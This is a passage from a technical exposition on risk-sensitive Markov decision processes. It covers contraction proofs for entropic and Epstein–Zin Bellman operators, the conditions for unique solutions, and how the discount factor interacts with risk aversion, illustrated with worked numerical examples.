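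The dual also shows how the recursive and static objectives differ. Written out over time, the recursive objective has a penalty of γ^(t+1)/θ per unit of relative entropy for distorting the transition at date t. In the static objective, the penalty is 1/θ at every date because its fading risk aversion cancels the discounting. Discounting shrinks the damage from a distant distortion in both problems, but it shrinks the penalty only in the recursive one, so the opponent in the static problem barely distorts distant transition probabilities.

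An entropic agent guards against wrong probabilities for transitions that its model allows, but no value of θ protects it against a transition that the model leaves out. This is because relative entropy is infinite if P̂ gives positive probability to a next state that P rules out.

### The same operator on an exponential scale

Define x(s,a) = exp(−(θ/γ)Q(s,a)), so that a high Q means a small x. With k = θ/γ, exponentiating the entropic equation for Q gives the previous section's recursion for x, now with a choice of action. Thoppe and colleagues call this operator F:

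F(x)(s,a) = exp(−(θ/γ)u(s,a)) Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) [min over a′ of x(s′,a′)]^γ

The logarithm is gone and the discount factor has become a power. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz exponentiate the value function with scale θ, which leaves the power outside the expectation, as (E[·])^γ. Using θ/γ instead moves the power inside, so F is a plain average over next states, which is useful for learning from single transitions.

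F is the old operator in new units, so it must still converge, but the distance has to change with the units. Since ln x = −(θ/γ)Q, the Thompson metric (the largest gap between logarithms) between two x's is θ/γ times the sup-norm distance between the corresponding Q's. The factor γ therefore carries over. Thoppe and colleagues also prove it directly. If y and x are a Thompson distance δ apart, then

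e^(−δ) y ≤ x ≤ e^δ y

These inequalities still hold after taking the minimum over actions. Raising both sides to the power γ changes the factors e^(±δ) to e^(±γδ), and averaging over next states preserves the new factors. So F(x) lies between e^(−γδ)F(y) and e^(γδ)F(y). This is the earlier proof with multiplication in place of addition, and with F(cx) = c^γ F(x) in place of the translation property.

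F is not a contraction in the ordinary distance |x − y|. With one state, one action, zero reward and γ = 0.9, F(x) = x^0.9. The points 0.01 and 0.02 are 0.01 apart, and F maps them to 0.0158 and 0.0296, which are 0.0137 apart. The distance between their logarithms is multiplied by exactly 0.9, falling from 0.693 to 0.624. The slope of x^0.9 exceeds 1 for all positive x below about 0.35 and grows without limit near zero, so no constant bounds how much F expands distances over all positive x.

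Exact value iteration on x still converges because it performs the same steps as value iteration on Q. But the Thompson contraction doesn't directly control algorithms that mix old and new estimates by ordinary addition, as Q-learning does.

### Which certainty equivalents the proof leaves out

The weights from the derivative are a quick test. The table gives them for the fair coin between 1 and 2:

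| Certainty equivalent | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| Entropic, θ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| CVaR, τ = ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus (θ/2) × variance, θ = 5 | 1.750 | −0.750 | 1 |
| Power, α = 2 | 0.889 | 0.222 | 1.111 |

Mean minus variance has the translation property but isn't monotone: a negative weight means that improving the good outcome lowers the value. This can make value iteration fail outright. Suppose an agent receives 10 in state A and then either stays there or falls into a worthless state for ever, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the equation for A is

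v = 10 + 0.9(v/2 − v²/8)

The equation has two solutions, 7.30 and −12.18. Value iteration starting from zero converges to neither. It produces 10, 3.25, 10.27 and 2.75, and eventually alternates between about 10.43 and 2.46. For the same problem, the entropic form has one solution, 10.62, and value iteration is within 0.01 of it after two rounds.

Mean-variance nevertheless appears on lists of optimized certainty equivalents, including the one in Mortensen and Talebi. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the underlying utility is a parabola that stays flat after its peak, so the optimized certainty equivalent equals mean minus half the variance only if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1. With equal chances of 0 and 2, both formulas give 0.5. If the 2 becomes 10, the optimized certainty equivalent stays at 0.5, while mean minus half the variance drops to −7.5. The contraction proof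 covers only the optimized certainty equivalent.

A certainty equivalent of the form U⁻¹(E[U(V)]) with smooth U satisfies the translation property only if U is linear or exponential. For a small gamble around a level w, the certainty equivalent is below the mean by about half the variance times −U″(w)/U′(w), the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Translation requires this difference to be the same at every w, so the coefficient must be constant. For the power form, the coefficient is α/w, which varies with w, so the weights needn't sum to 1.

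The proof also requires γ < 1 and an aggregator that adds the reward to γ times the certainty equivalent. At γ = 1, it shows only that distances between value functions don't grow. For undiscounted risk-sensitive control, *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026) proves only a local contraction. The Epstein–Zin recursion lacks both the additive aggregator and the translation property, so its convergence needs a different proof.

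## When does the Epstein–Zin equation have exactly one solution?

If all rewards lie between two positive constants, the Epstein–Zin equation has exactly one solution that is bounded and bounded away from zero. Value iteration converges to it for every γ below 1 and every α and ψ. The proof must compare value functions by their ratios because the absolute differences between them can grow. If some reward is zero, the equation can have two solutions that lead to different actions.

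With p = 1 − 1/ψ as shorthand, the Epstein–Zin Bellman operator is

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ (1−γ)u(s,a)^p + γM(v)(s,a)^p ]^(1/p)

where M is the power certainty equivalent with relative risk aversion α. The exponent p is positive if ψ is above 1 and negative if ψ is below 1.

### Absolute gaps can grow

For a fixed action, raising the value of a next state s′ by a small amount raises the current value by that amount times

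γ (Tv/M)^(1/ψ) × P(s′)(M/v(s′))^α

Suppose γ = 0.95, α = 10, and the next value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. M is then about 1.080. If the current reward is also 1.080, so is the current value, because the CES aggregator is a weighted mean of the reward and M. The derivative of the current value with respect to M is then 0.95 for any ψ. The derivatives of M with respect to the two next values are about 1.078 for the outcome 1 and 0.001 for the outcome 2, so the derivatives of the current value with respect to the next values sum to 0.95 × 1.079 ≈ 1.025. Raising both next values by a small d therefore raises the current value by about 1.025d, so T is not a contraction in the sup norm.

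The same absolute increase is proportionally larger for the worse outcome, and the power form gives that outcome most of the weight. The problem is worse when the bad outcome is rare. If the probability of an outcome of 1 falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the reward again equals M (now 1.636), the derivatives sum to about 1.43.

The aggregator can also enlarge absolute gaps, even without risk. With ψ = 2, a reward of 10 and a certain next value of 1, its derivative with respect to the next value is 1.053.

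Value iteration can still converge despite these expansions. In the example with equal odds, suppose the next states are permanent and yield 1 or 2 forever. After one round, a small error d in every state becomes 1.025d in the current state but 0.95d in the two permanent states. From then on, the error in the current state also shrinks by about 5 percent per round.

### Ratios always shrink

Suppose two positive value functions v and w are a Thompson distance δ apart, so that

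e^(−δ)w ≤ v ≤ e^δ w

The power certainty equivalent is monotone, and multiplying all outcomes by a constant multiplies it by the same constant. Applying M to all three terms therefore gives

e^(−δ)M(w) ≤ M(v) ≤ e^δ M(w)

so M never increases Thompson distance, whatever α is. The aggregator then reduces it. Differentiating the logarithm of the CES formula with respect to ln M gives

share = γM^p / [ (1−γ)u^p + γM^p ]

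This is the future's share of the current value. A 1 percent rise in M raises the current value by about that share of 1 percent. The share is below 1 whenever u and M are positive and finite. In the coin example it is 0.95, so a 1 percent error in both next values becomes a 0.95 percent error in the current value.

A contraction needs a single bound below 1 for all states and actions. Let the rewards lie in [b₀, b₁] with b₀ > 0, and let R = b₁/b₀. Both M and the aggregator are averages, so T maps functions with values in [b₀, b₁] back into that range. Within it, the share is largest if u and M are at opposite ends: a low reward and a high future for ψ > 1, or a high reward and a low future for ψ < 1. In both cases its largest value is

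λ = γ / [ γ + (1−γ)R^(−|p|) ]

which is below 1 for every finite R. Taking the maximum over actions preserves the ratio bounds, so T multiplies Thompson distance by at most λ. Banach's theorem then gives one fixed point and convergence to it.

No bounded solution that stays above some positive constant can take values outside [b₀, b₁]. Widening the range to include such a solution would raise λ but keep it below 1, so the wider range would also contain only one solution.

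The table gives λ for γ = 0.95:

| ψ | Rewards from 1 to 2 | Rewards from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.999995 |

These are worst cases, and convergence is often faster. If rewards have no positive lower bound or no upper bound, λ rises to 1 unless ψ = 1. Growing rewards require separate conditions.

At ψ = 1, the CES form becomes u^(1−γ)M^γ and the share is always γ. Taking logarithms turns the whole recursion into

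ln v = max over a of { (1−γ) ln u − (γ/(α−1)) ln E[exp(−(α−1) ln v(s′))] }

This is the entropic recursion for ln v, with θ = α − 1 and reward (1−γ) ln u, so the proof from the previous section applies with contraction factor γ.

### Zero can be a second solution

When ψ ≤ 1, v = 0 also solves the equation, whatever the rewards. No current reward can compensate for a future worth nothing, so the current value is zero too. The uniqueness result doesn't rule out this solution because it covers only functions that stay above a positive constant.

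Value iteration that starts at zero stays at zero. Starting at a small positive value works but can be slow. With a constant reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.5, starting at 0.01 takes 180 rounds to get within 0.01 of the true value of 1. Starting at the lowest or highest reward avoids getting stuck at zero.

In *Do Not Blame Bellman*, Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024) remark that zero is not a solution for empirically plausible elasticities, which implies that they consider plausible values of ψ to be above 1. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak cite estimates of p between −1 and −0.25, which put ψ between 0.5 and 0.8. Economists use both ranges, so a general solver should not start at zero.

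When ψ is above 1, the current value is positive if the current reward is positive, even if the future is worth nothing. Values of zero can therefore undermine uniqueness only if rewards can also be zero.

### Proofs that change the variable

Several published proofs rewrite the equation instead of changing the distance. Ren and Stachurski use x = v^(1−α), which makes the expectation linear. With q = (1−α)/(1−1/ψ), the right-hand side becomes

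[ (1−γ)u^p + γ(E[x(s′)])^(1/q) ]^q

If α is above 1, a higher v means a lower x, so the agent minimises this expression instead of maximising it.

For a fixed action, the expression is convex in x if q is between 0 and 1, and concave if q is negative or above 1. Maximising over actions preserves convexity and minimising preserves concavity, so Ren and Stachurski can apply Du's 1990 fixed-point theorem for monotone convex or concave operators when they maximise convex expressions or minimise concave ones. In one dimension, the idea is that a convex curve cannot cross the 45-degree line twice if it starts on or above the line and ends strictly below it.

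The shape matches in all the regimes they study, which have α above 1/ψ:

| Regime | q | Problem in x | Shape | Ren and Stachurski | Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ψ < α < 1 | 0 to 1 | max | convex | yes | yes |
| 1/ψ < 1 < α | negative | min | concave | yes | no |
| 1 < 1/ψ < α | above 1 | min | concave | yes | yes |
| α < 1/ψ < 1 | above 1 | max | concave | no | yes |
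| 1 < α < 1/ψ | 0 to 1 | min | convex | no | yes |
| α < 1 < 1/ψ | negative | max | concave | no | no |

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2024) use Banach's theorem for the regimes marked in the last column. This approach doesn't need the kind of boundary conditions that Du's theorem and the Thompson metric require, and it allows some unbounded rewards. They also report better bounds on how fast value iteration converges than Du's theorem gives.

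Two changes of variable show why an ordinary contraction is available in exactly these regimes. For q above 1, let w = v^p. The equation becomes

w = (1−γ)u^p + γ(E[w(s′)^q])^(1/q)

with a maximum over actions if p is positive and a minimum if p is negative. The last term is γ times a q-norm. By the triangle inequality, the q-norms of two functions differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions, so the operator is a sup-norm contraction in w with factor γ.

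For q between 0 and 1, writing the equation in Ren and Stachurski's variable x gives a contraction, so there is exactly one solution. The derivative of the transformed expression with respect to E[x] is γ^q × share^(1−q), which is at most γ^q. For example, the contraction factor is about 0.975 when γ = 0.95 and q = 0.5.

If α and ψ are both above 1 or both below 1, q is negative and neither substitution gives a contraction. QuantEcon's sample program uses α = 3 and ψ = 4, so q ≈ −2.67. Ren and Stachurski cover such parameters with Du's theorem, but they require strictly positive rewards.

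The change of variable can greatly improve the guarantee. Suppose rewards range from 1 to 10, with γ = 0.95, ψ = 0.5 and α = 5, and value iteration starts from any v with values between 1 and 10. The Thompson bound guarantees an error below 0.01 in v after 1,475 rounds. Here w = 1/v and q = 4, so the contraction in w has factor 0.95 and guarantees the same accuracy after 178 rounds. The algorithm performs the same computation in both cases.

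### Subhomogeneity covers every regime

The pairing of CES aggregator and entropic certainty equivalent in Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's 2026 paper gives the agent constant absolute risk aversion θ and a separate ψ. The entropic form doesn't scale with its argument, but it is subhomogeneous:

M(cv) ≥ cM(v) for 0 < c < 1

Halving a gamble's payoffs reduces its entropic risk penalty by more than half. For a coin flip between 1 and 2 at θ = 1, half the certainty equivalent is 0.690, while the certainty equivalent of a flip between 0.5 and 1 is 0.719.

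The Thompson argument uses only this inequality and the monotonicity of M. If v ≥ e^(−δ)w, then M(v) ≥ M(e^(−δ)w) ≥ e^(−δ)M(w), and exchanging v and w gives the other bound. The proof therefore also works for the entropic form, with the same λ.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak take a slightly different path. They first construct a solution by applying T repeatedly to a constant lower bound. The operator is monotone, so the guesses rise, and since they are bounded they converge to a solution. For uniqueness, they prove that T is strongly subhomogeneous: there is a continuous increasing function g with c < g(c) < 1 and

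T(cv) ≥ g(c)Tv

for every c between 0 and 1. If a guess is at least the fraction t₀ of the solution v* and at most v*/t₀, then after one round those limits are t₁v* and v*/t₁, with t₁ = g(t₀). The fractions keep rising and can only stop at 1, so every guess converges to v* and no other solution is possible.

They derive g explicitly. In terms of λ, with b₀ and b₁ as the bounds on values, it is

g(c) = [ 1 − λ + λc^p ]^(1/p)

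Repeating this n times gives t_n = [1 − λⁿ(1 − t₀^p)]^(1/p), so the largest share of the future sets the rate in this proof too. The proof's error bound, b₁(1/t_n − 1), guarantees an error below 0.01 after 1,735 rounds in the example above, compared with 1,475 for the Thompson bound. With ψ = 2, it guarantees this after 438 rounds, compared with 470 for the Thompson bound.

The method also covers the power certainty equivalent for every combination of α and ψ in the table, including the α < 1 < 1/ψ regime that the other two papers leave out. Rewards must be bounded and stay above a positive constant. Du's theorem would not help with the entropic version, because the CES–entropic operator is concave for each fixed action but may not be concave after maximizing over actions.

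These results build on Marinacci and Montrucchio's 2010 classification of aggregators. They call an aggregator W Blackwell-type if it shrinks absolute gaps in future value by a fixed factor. They call it Thompson-type if W(x,0) is positive for x > 0 and W is "concave at 0", meaning that W(x,cy) ≥ cW(x,y) + (1−c)W(x,0) for c between 0 and 1. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak report that a Thompson-type aggregator and a subhomogeneous certainty equivalent give each consumption plan a unique recursive utility.

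The CES aggregator is Thompson-type for ψ above 1. For ψ below 1 it is neither type, because W(x,0) = 0. The Thompson metric still works in that case, provided rewards and values stay away from zero. (The abstract of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's 2024 paper describes its aggregators as Thompson-type, but by the definition in their 2026 paper this is true only of those with ψ above 1.)

### What the proofs say about policies

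A unique solution of the Bellman equation is useful only if it equals the value of the best policy. For a stationary policy f, the value v_f has to satisfy

v_f(s) = W( u(s,f(s)), M(v_f)(s,f(s)) )

This is the Bellman equation without the maximum, which economists call the Koopmans equation. With bounded positive rewards, the Thompson proof applies to it unchanged, so each stationary policy has exactly one value function in the range bounded away from zero.

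Any policy f* that is greedy for the Bellman solution v* is then optimal. Since v* solves the Koopmans equation for f*, and that equation has only one solution, v* is the value of f*. Any other policy f satisfies T_f v* ≤ v*, where T_f is the operator for its Koopmans equation. Applying T_f repeatedly gives v_f ≤ v*, where v_f is the value of f.

Ren and Stachurski prove these results for compact state spaces, continuous positive rewards and transitions, and compact action sets that vary continuously with the state. Value iteration converges uniformly at a geometric rate, a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for v*, and at least one such policy exists. But they compare only stationary policies, and an agent might also want to change its policy over time or make it depend on the history.

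Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's 2026 paper covers those policies too. It defines the utility of a policy over n periods and then lets n grow. The last period has no future term, so its utility is (1−γ)^(1/p) times its reward. With a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the utility over twenty periods is 0.41 at ψ = 2 and 1.56 at ψ = 0.5. As n grows, the first rises to 1 and the second falls to 1. This definition avoids the zero solution at ψ < 1 because it drops the last period's future term instead of setting it to zero.

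Under their continuity and compactness conditions, some stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, including those that depend on history. They prove this for the entropic certainty equivalent and state that the same steps work for the power form. The conditions do not require a compact state space, and they hold automatically in an MDP with finitely many states and actions.

### A Bellman solution that no policy delivers

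If the Koopmans equation has a unique solution for every policy, then the Bellman equation has a unique solution too. Bloise and colleagues prove this for general monotone aggregators under mild continuity conditions. Let v_low and v_high be the smallest and largest Bellman solutions, and let f be a greedy policy for v_high. The Bellman operator maximizes over policies and leaves v_low unchanged, so T_f v_low ≤ v_low. Applying T_f repeatedly to v_low therefore never increases the value, and it converges to a solution of the Koopmans equation for f that is at most v_low. Since f is greedy for v_high, v_high solves the same equation. By assumption that equation has only one solution, so v_high ≤ v_low, and the two are equal.

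The converse is false, and a small Epstein–Zin problem shows what can go wrong. Let γ = 0.95 and ψ = α = 2. An agent in state A can wait, which pays 0. With equal probability, it then stays in A or moves to B, where it receives 1 for ever. The value of B is 1. If the agent always waits, the value a of state A satisfies

a = 0.9025 × 2a/(1+a)

This equation has two solutions, a = 0 and a = 0.805. Zero is a solution because, at α = 2, any chance of a worthless future makes the certainty equivalent zero.

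Now let the agent also quit, which gives it 0.1 in every period from then on. The Bellman equation in A becomes

a = max{ 0.1, 0.9025 × 2a/(1+a) }

With the option to quit, the optimality equation has only one solution, 0.805, because quitting rules out zero. The greedy policy is to wait forever. That policy's Koopmans equation hasn't changed, so both 0.805 and zero still solve it and the policy's value is undetermined. If the value is zero, the agent would do better to quit immediately.

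If utility is defined as the limit of finite-horizon utilities, waiting forever is worth 0. State A is worth 0.164 if the agent plans to quit after one wait, 0.588 if it plans to quit after five, and 0.790 after ten. Each additional wait brings the value closer to the Bellman solution of 0.805, but no policy reaches it, so no policy is optimal.

The zero reward causes this. If waiting pays 0.0001 instead, waiting forever has a single positive value, 0.807. So Ren and Stachurski's condition that rewards be strictly positive is essential in the 1/ψ < 1 < α regime. They note that non-negative rewards are enough if 1/ψ < α < 1.

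The number of solutions also depends on the certainty equivalent. With the entropic form at θ = 1, the original waiting problem has only one solution, 0.815, because an entropic agent doesn't treat a value of zero as infinitely bad. For this form and ψ above 1, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak replace the positive lower bound on rewards with a weaker condition. After two rounds of value iteration from zero, the value in every state must be above some fixed positive constant. The greedy policy must meet a similar condition to be guaranteed optimal. Their example is a saver whose reward from consuming c is c/(c+1). Even a saver with no wealth has a positive value if future income is random and can be positive.

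### Choosing among several solutions

Multiple solutions can occur even with bounded rewards and no risk. In an example by Bloise and colleagues, an agent has a stock x between 0 and 1 and consumes an amount z of it. The Bellman equation is

v(x) = max over z of min{ x, γz + v(x−z) }

Both v(x) = γx and v(x) = x solve the Bellman equation. Under v(x) = x, the best policy is never to consume anything. The Koopmans equation for that policy is v(x) = min{x, v(x)}, which holds for every v with v(x) ≤ x. The Bellman equation has more than one solution because this policy's Koopmans equation does, which is why the paper is subtitled *It Is Koopmans' Fault*.

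Bloise and colleagues recommend the largest solution if every solution represents a legitimate objective. Under their conditions, value iteration started from an upper bound converges to it, and some stationary policy achieves it under the largest utility consistent with the aggregator. The smallest solution has no such guarantee about policies, because its greedy policy may fail to achieve it, or only policies that change over time may approach it. In the waiting problem, waiting for ever is worth 0.805 under their rule and zero under the finite-horizon limit. Which rule is right depends on the agent's preferences, which the equation alone doesn't determine.

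Under ordinary discounting, the discounted sum of rewards identifies the intended solution. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, give an example where the Bellman equation also has spurious ones. An agent with stock x consumes z, enjoys √(z+1) − 1, and carries over the rest, which grows by a factor of 1/γ. The true value is

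v(x) = [ √((1−γ)x + 1) − 1 ] / (1−γ)

But v(x) = kx is also a solution for any k ≥ ½. With γ = 0.95 and x = 100, the true value is 28.99, which the agent achieves by consuming 5 in every period. The spurious solution with k = ½ gives 50, and its policy is to consume nothing. The agent postpones consumption forever, but the value it expects from consuming later never shrinks, because the stock grows as fast as discounting reduces that value.

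Restricting the search to functions bounded by a multiple of √x removes these solutions and leaves only the true one. The reward from consuming the whole stock is at most √x, and the true value is at most √x/(1−γ), so the true value satisfies the restriction. A value proportional to x violates it because it eventually exceeds any multiple of √x.

Bloise and colleagues also show that one can cap the values, solve the capped problem by an ordinary contraction, and then raise the cap. In problems with no upper limit on rewards, this selects the smallest solution, the opposite of the rule in *Do Not Blame Bellman*. The two recommendations are compatible because the larger solutions in these problems don't correspond to any discounted sum. The method requires the capped problem to have only one solution, and they warn that Epstein–Zin problems may fail this condition. In the waiting problem, for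 example, all rewards are already at most 1, and capping the values doesn't remove the solution at zero.

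## How do the discount factor and risk aversion interact?

In the entropic recursion, a higher discount factor γ amplifies the effect of risk aversion. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's caution depends on θ/(1−γ) rather than on θ alone, so a θ that barely matters at γ = 0.9 can dominate every choice at γ = 0.999. In the Epstein–Zin recursion, α doesn't need this rescaling, but if consumption grows without limit, whether lifetime value exists depends on γ, α and ψ together. The entropic recursion has a similar existence problem at γ = 1.

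### The product θ/(1−γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), the discounted total of a reward of 1 for ever. Multiplying the entropic Bellman equation by 1−γ and writing v̄ = (1−γ)v puts values back on a scale from 0 to 1:

v̄(s) = max over a of { (1−γ)u(s,a) + γM( v̄(s′); θ/(1−γ) ) }

On this fixed scale, the agent's risk aversion is κ = θ/(1−γ). With θ = 0.1, κ is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999.

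The size of κ limits how far the certainty equivalent can be from the mean and from the worst case. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard bound that the entropic value is below the mean by at most θ/8 times the squared range of outcomes. On the scale from 0 to 1, this is κ/8, so an agent with κ = 0.01 is almost risk-neutral about any single transition. If the worst next state has probability p, then E[exp(−κv̄)] is at least p·exp(−κ min v̄), so the certainty equivalent exceeds the worst outcome by at most ln(1/p)/κ, which approaches zero as κ grows.

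The same ratio governs learning, since Mortensen and Talebi find that the worst-case number of samples grows exponentially in it.

### When patience leads to worst-case choice

If θ stays fixed while γ approaches 1, κ goes to infinity, which suggests that a very patient agent always plans for the worst. That is true only of gambles with permanent consequences. Take the job-offer lotteries again, now with rewards of 0 or 1: a lifetime lottery, settled by one coin flip, and a repeated lottery, with a new flip at every step. The table gives the value of each just before the first flip, at θ = 0.1:

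| γ | Mean of either lottery | Lifetime lottery | Repeated lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3.80 | 4.88 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 6.93 | 48.8 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 6.93 | 488 |

As γ approaches 1, the value of the lifetime lottery levels off at ln(2)/θ ≈ 6.93. At γ = 0.999, the agent prefers a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards to a 50 percent chance of a reward of 1 per step forever. The repeated lottery is still worth 97.5 percent of its mean, because each flip changes the total by at most 1, regardless of γ.

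The agent's caution at each transition depends on θ times the gap between the best and worst next-state values. This gap grows at most in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and it grows that fast if some states are traps. If the agent can recover from any state in a few steps, the gap stays bounded as γ approaches 1, and so does the agent's caution.

Near the worst-case limit, the agent judges a gamble mainly by its worst permanent outcome, and probabilities affect its valuation only through their logarithm. Cutting the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.01 percent is worth ln(100)/θ, or 46 units of reward at θ = 0.1, whether the disaster reduces reward by a thousand units or a million.

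A modeller who raises γ could lower θ to keep θ/(1−γ) constant. This preserves the attitude to lifetime lotteries but makes the agent nearly risk-neutral about repeated ones. No choice of θ keeps both attitudes fixed, so the right adjustment depends on which gambles the MDP contains.

### Where the safe-or-risky choice flips

In the safe-or-risky problem by Thoppe and colleagues, the safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 percent chance of leading to a trap with a value of −10/(1−γ), which is −100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

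For a risk-neutral agent, the value q of the risky action satisfies

q = 1 + 0.9(0.99q − 0.01 × 100)

so q = 0.1/0.109 ≈ 0.917. Playing safe once and taking the risk afterwards is worth 0.9 times that, or 0.826, so the agent takes the risk at once.

For a risk-averse agent that would otherwise play safe for ever, the risky action is worth

1 − (0.9/θ) ln( 0.99 + 0.01e^(100θ) )

At θ = 0.1 this is −47.59. The choice flips where the expression equals zero, at θ ≈ 0.0021:

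| θ | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | risky |
| 0.001 | 0.491 | risky |
| 0.002 | 0.043 | risky |
| 0.01 | −0.533 | safe |
| 0.1 | −47.59 | safe |
| 1 | −84.86 | safe |
| no limit | −89 | safe |

The θ = 0.1 in the original example is therefore almost fifty times the value needed to change the decision. It is also well above θ ≈ 0.046, where the two terms inside the logarithm are equal. Above that value, the trap dominates and the certainty equivalent is close to −100 + 4.6/θ.

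The flip point falls from 0.194 at γ = 0.5 to 0.033 at γ = 0.8. Above γ = 0.909 it disappears, because even a risk-neutral agent then plays safe. A higher γ makes the risky action less attractive to any agent here because it raises the expected loss from the trap. It also widens the gap between outcomes, which matters only to a risk-averse agent.

We can isolate γ's effect on risk aversion by shrinking the chance of the trap as γ rises, so that the expected discounted loss stays at 0.5, half of the immediate gain. A risk-neutral agent then takes the risk at every γ. The risk-averse agent switches to the safe action at θ ≈ 0.0127 for γ = 0.9 and at θ ≈ 0.00126 for γ = 0.99. When the trap is rare, the agent is approximately indifferent when e^x − 1 = 2x, where x = 10θ/(1−γ), so it switches at a fixed value of θ/(1−γ), about 0.126.

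### Changing the units of reward

Multiplying all rewards by w has the same effect as multiplying θ by w. To see this, let v solve the recursion with rewards wu and risk aversion θ. The entropic form satisfies M(wX; θ) = wM(X; wθ), so dividing the recursion by w gives

v/w = max over a of { u + γM( v/w; wθ ) }

If a programmer switches the rewards from dollars to cents, θ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001 to keep the agent's behaviour the same. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every value and doesn't change the agent's choices.

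Mortensen and Talebi use these facts in Remark 1 to justify working with rewards in [0,1]. They write that rewards spanning a range w are equivalent to rewards in [0,1] with risk parameter θ/w, but the correct parameter is wθ, as their own calculation shows.

The slip could reverse a decision. Rewards in the safe-or-risky problem run from −10 to 1, so w = 11. When the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, θ = 0.1 becomes 1.1, and κ is 11. Someone who followed the prose would use 0.0091 instead of 1.1. In the original units that is a risk aversion of 0.00083, which is below the flip point, so the agent would take the risk.

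### Where the discount factor goes

Some recursions discount before applying the certainty equivalent, using M(γV) instead of the standard γM(V). If V is 0 or 10 with equal probability, γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, then γM(V) is 3.42 and M(γV) is 3.52.

The two recursions are the same model with different labels. Since M(γV; θ) = γM(V; γθ), a recursion with the discount factor inside and risk aversion θ equals the standard recursion with risk aversion γθ. Thoppe and colleagues write their operator both ways, with θ/γ when γ is inside the expectation and θ when it is outside:

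Q(s,a) = M( u(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′); θ/γ ) = u(s,a) + γM( max Q(s′,a′); θ )

The conversion reduces θ by 1 percent at γ = 0.99 and by half at γ = 0.5. In either version, the factor γ applies once and the agent's risk aversion stays constant over time, whereas under the static objective it shrinks as θγᵗ.

For the power certainty equivalent a constant passes straight through, M(γV) = γM(V), so placement relative to M doesn't matter. What matters in the Epstein–Zin recursion is that the CES aggregator discounts a power of the future value. With p = 1 − 1/ψ,

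γM^p = (γ^(1/p) M)^p

so the factor that multiplies the certainty equivalent itself is γ^(1/p). With γ = 0.99, that is 0.980 at ψ = 2 and 0.970 at ψ = 1.5. At ψ = 0.5 it is 1.010, which is above 1.

### Epstein–Zin agents and growing consumption

Relative risk aversion α, unlike θ, does not need to be rescaled. At ψ = 1, the recursion is entropic in ln v, and the factor 1−γ in the reward (1−γ) ln u cancels the 1/(1−γ) in the value. For example, suppose an agent with α = 5 is about to flip a coin that determines whether it consumes 1 or 2 in every period. It values this gamble at 1.171 whatever γ is.

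Growth brings γ and α together in another way. The uniqueness results in the previous section assumed rewards between two positive constants, but consumption in most macroeconomic models grows without limit. Suppose it grows by a random factor g each period, independent of the past. Doubling consumption at every date doubles the value, so the value is a multiple φ of current consumption. Substituting v = φc into the recursion and dividing by consumption gives

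φ^p = (1−γ) + Λφ^p

Λ = γM(g)^p = γ( E[g^(1−α)] )^((1−1/ψ)/(1−α))

A positive, finite φ exists exactly when Λ < 1, and then φ^p = (1−γ)/(1−Λ).

The table takes ln g to be normal with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.03, so that M(g) = exp(0.02 + (1−α) × 0.00045), and sets γ = 0.99:

| α | M(g) | Λ at ψ = 0.5 | Λ at ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0207 | 0.970 | 1.0002 |
| 10 | 1.0161 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
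| 50 | 0.9980 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.9758 | 1.015 | 0.978 |

Higher risk aversion α always lowers M(g), the risk-adjusted growth factor. When ψ is below 1, p is negative, so a lower M(g) raises Λ, and the value ceases to exist at α ≈ 68. When ψ is above 1, p is positive, so a lower M(g) lowers Λ. At ψ = 2, a finite value exists only if α is above about 0.78, which rules out a risk-neutral agent.

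Iterating the equation for φ^p gives the sum (1−γ)(1 + Λ + Λ² + …), which diverges if Λ ≥ 1. If ψ is above 1, p is positive and the value goes to infinity, because the future grows faster than the agent discounts it. If ψ is below 1, p is negative, so φ falls to zero as φ^p goes to infinity. The agent then regards a consumption stream whose risk-adjusted level keeps shrinking as worthless, even though consumption is positive and its mean grows by 2 percent a period. At ψ = 0.5, the value per unit of consumption is 2.57 at α = 10 and 0.80 at α = 50, and it reaches zero at the threshold.

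Λ also determines how fast value iteration converges, because each round multiplies the error in φ^p by exactly Λ. At α = 10, reducing that error by a factor of ten takes 89 rounds with ψ = 0.5 and 1,110 with ψ = 2. At ψ = 1, where the iteration is on ln φ, the same reduction in the error in ln φ takes 230 rounds, because Λ then equals γ regardless of α and g.

Even at ψ = 1, the certainty equivalent must be finite, and extremely bad growth can make it zero. For this case, *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) proves that a solution exists and is unique on unbounded state spaces, with growth that may depend on the past, if the growth of per-period utility satisfies a thin-tail condition. It also notes that uniqueness can fail for the model in general. Hansen and Scheinkman had earlier proved existence but not uniqueness.

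### Growth that depends on the state

If growth is persistent, a bad period makes further bad periods more likely, and a one-period average understates the risk. The remedy is to measure growth over many periods. Let K be the matrix with entries

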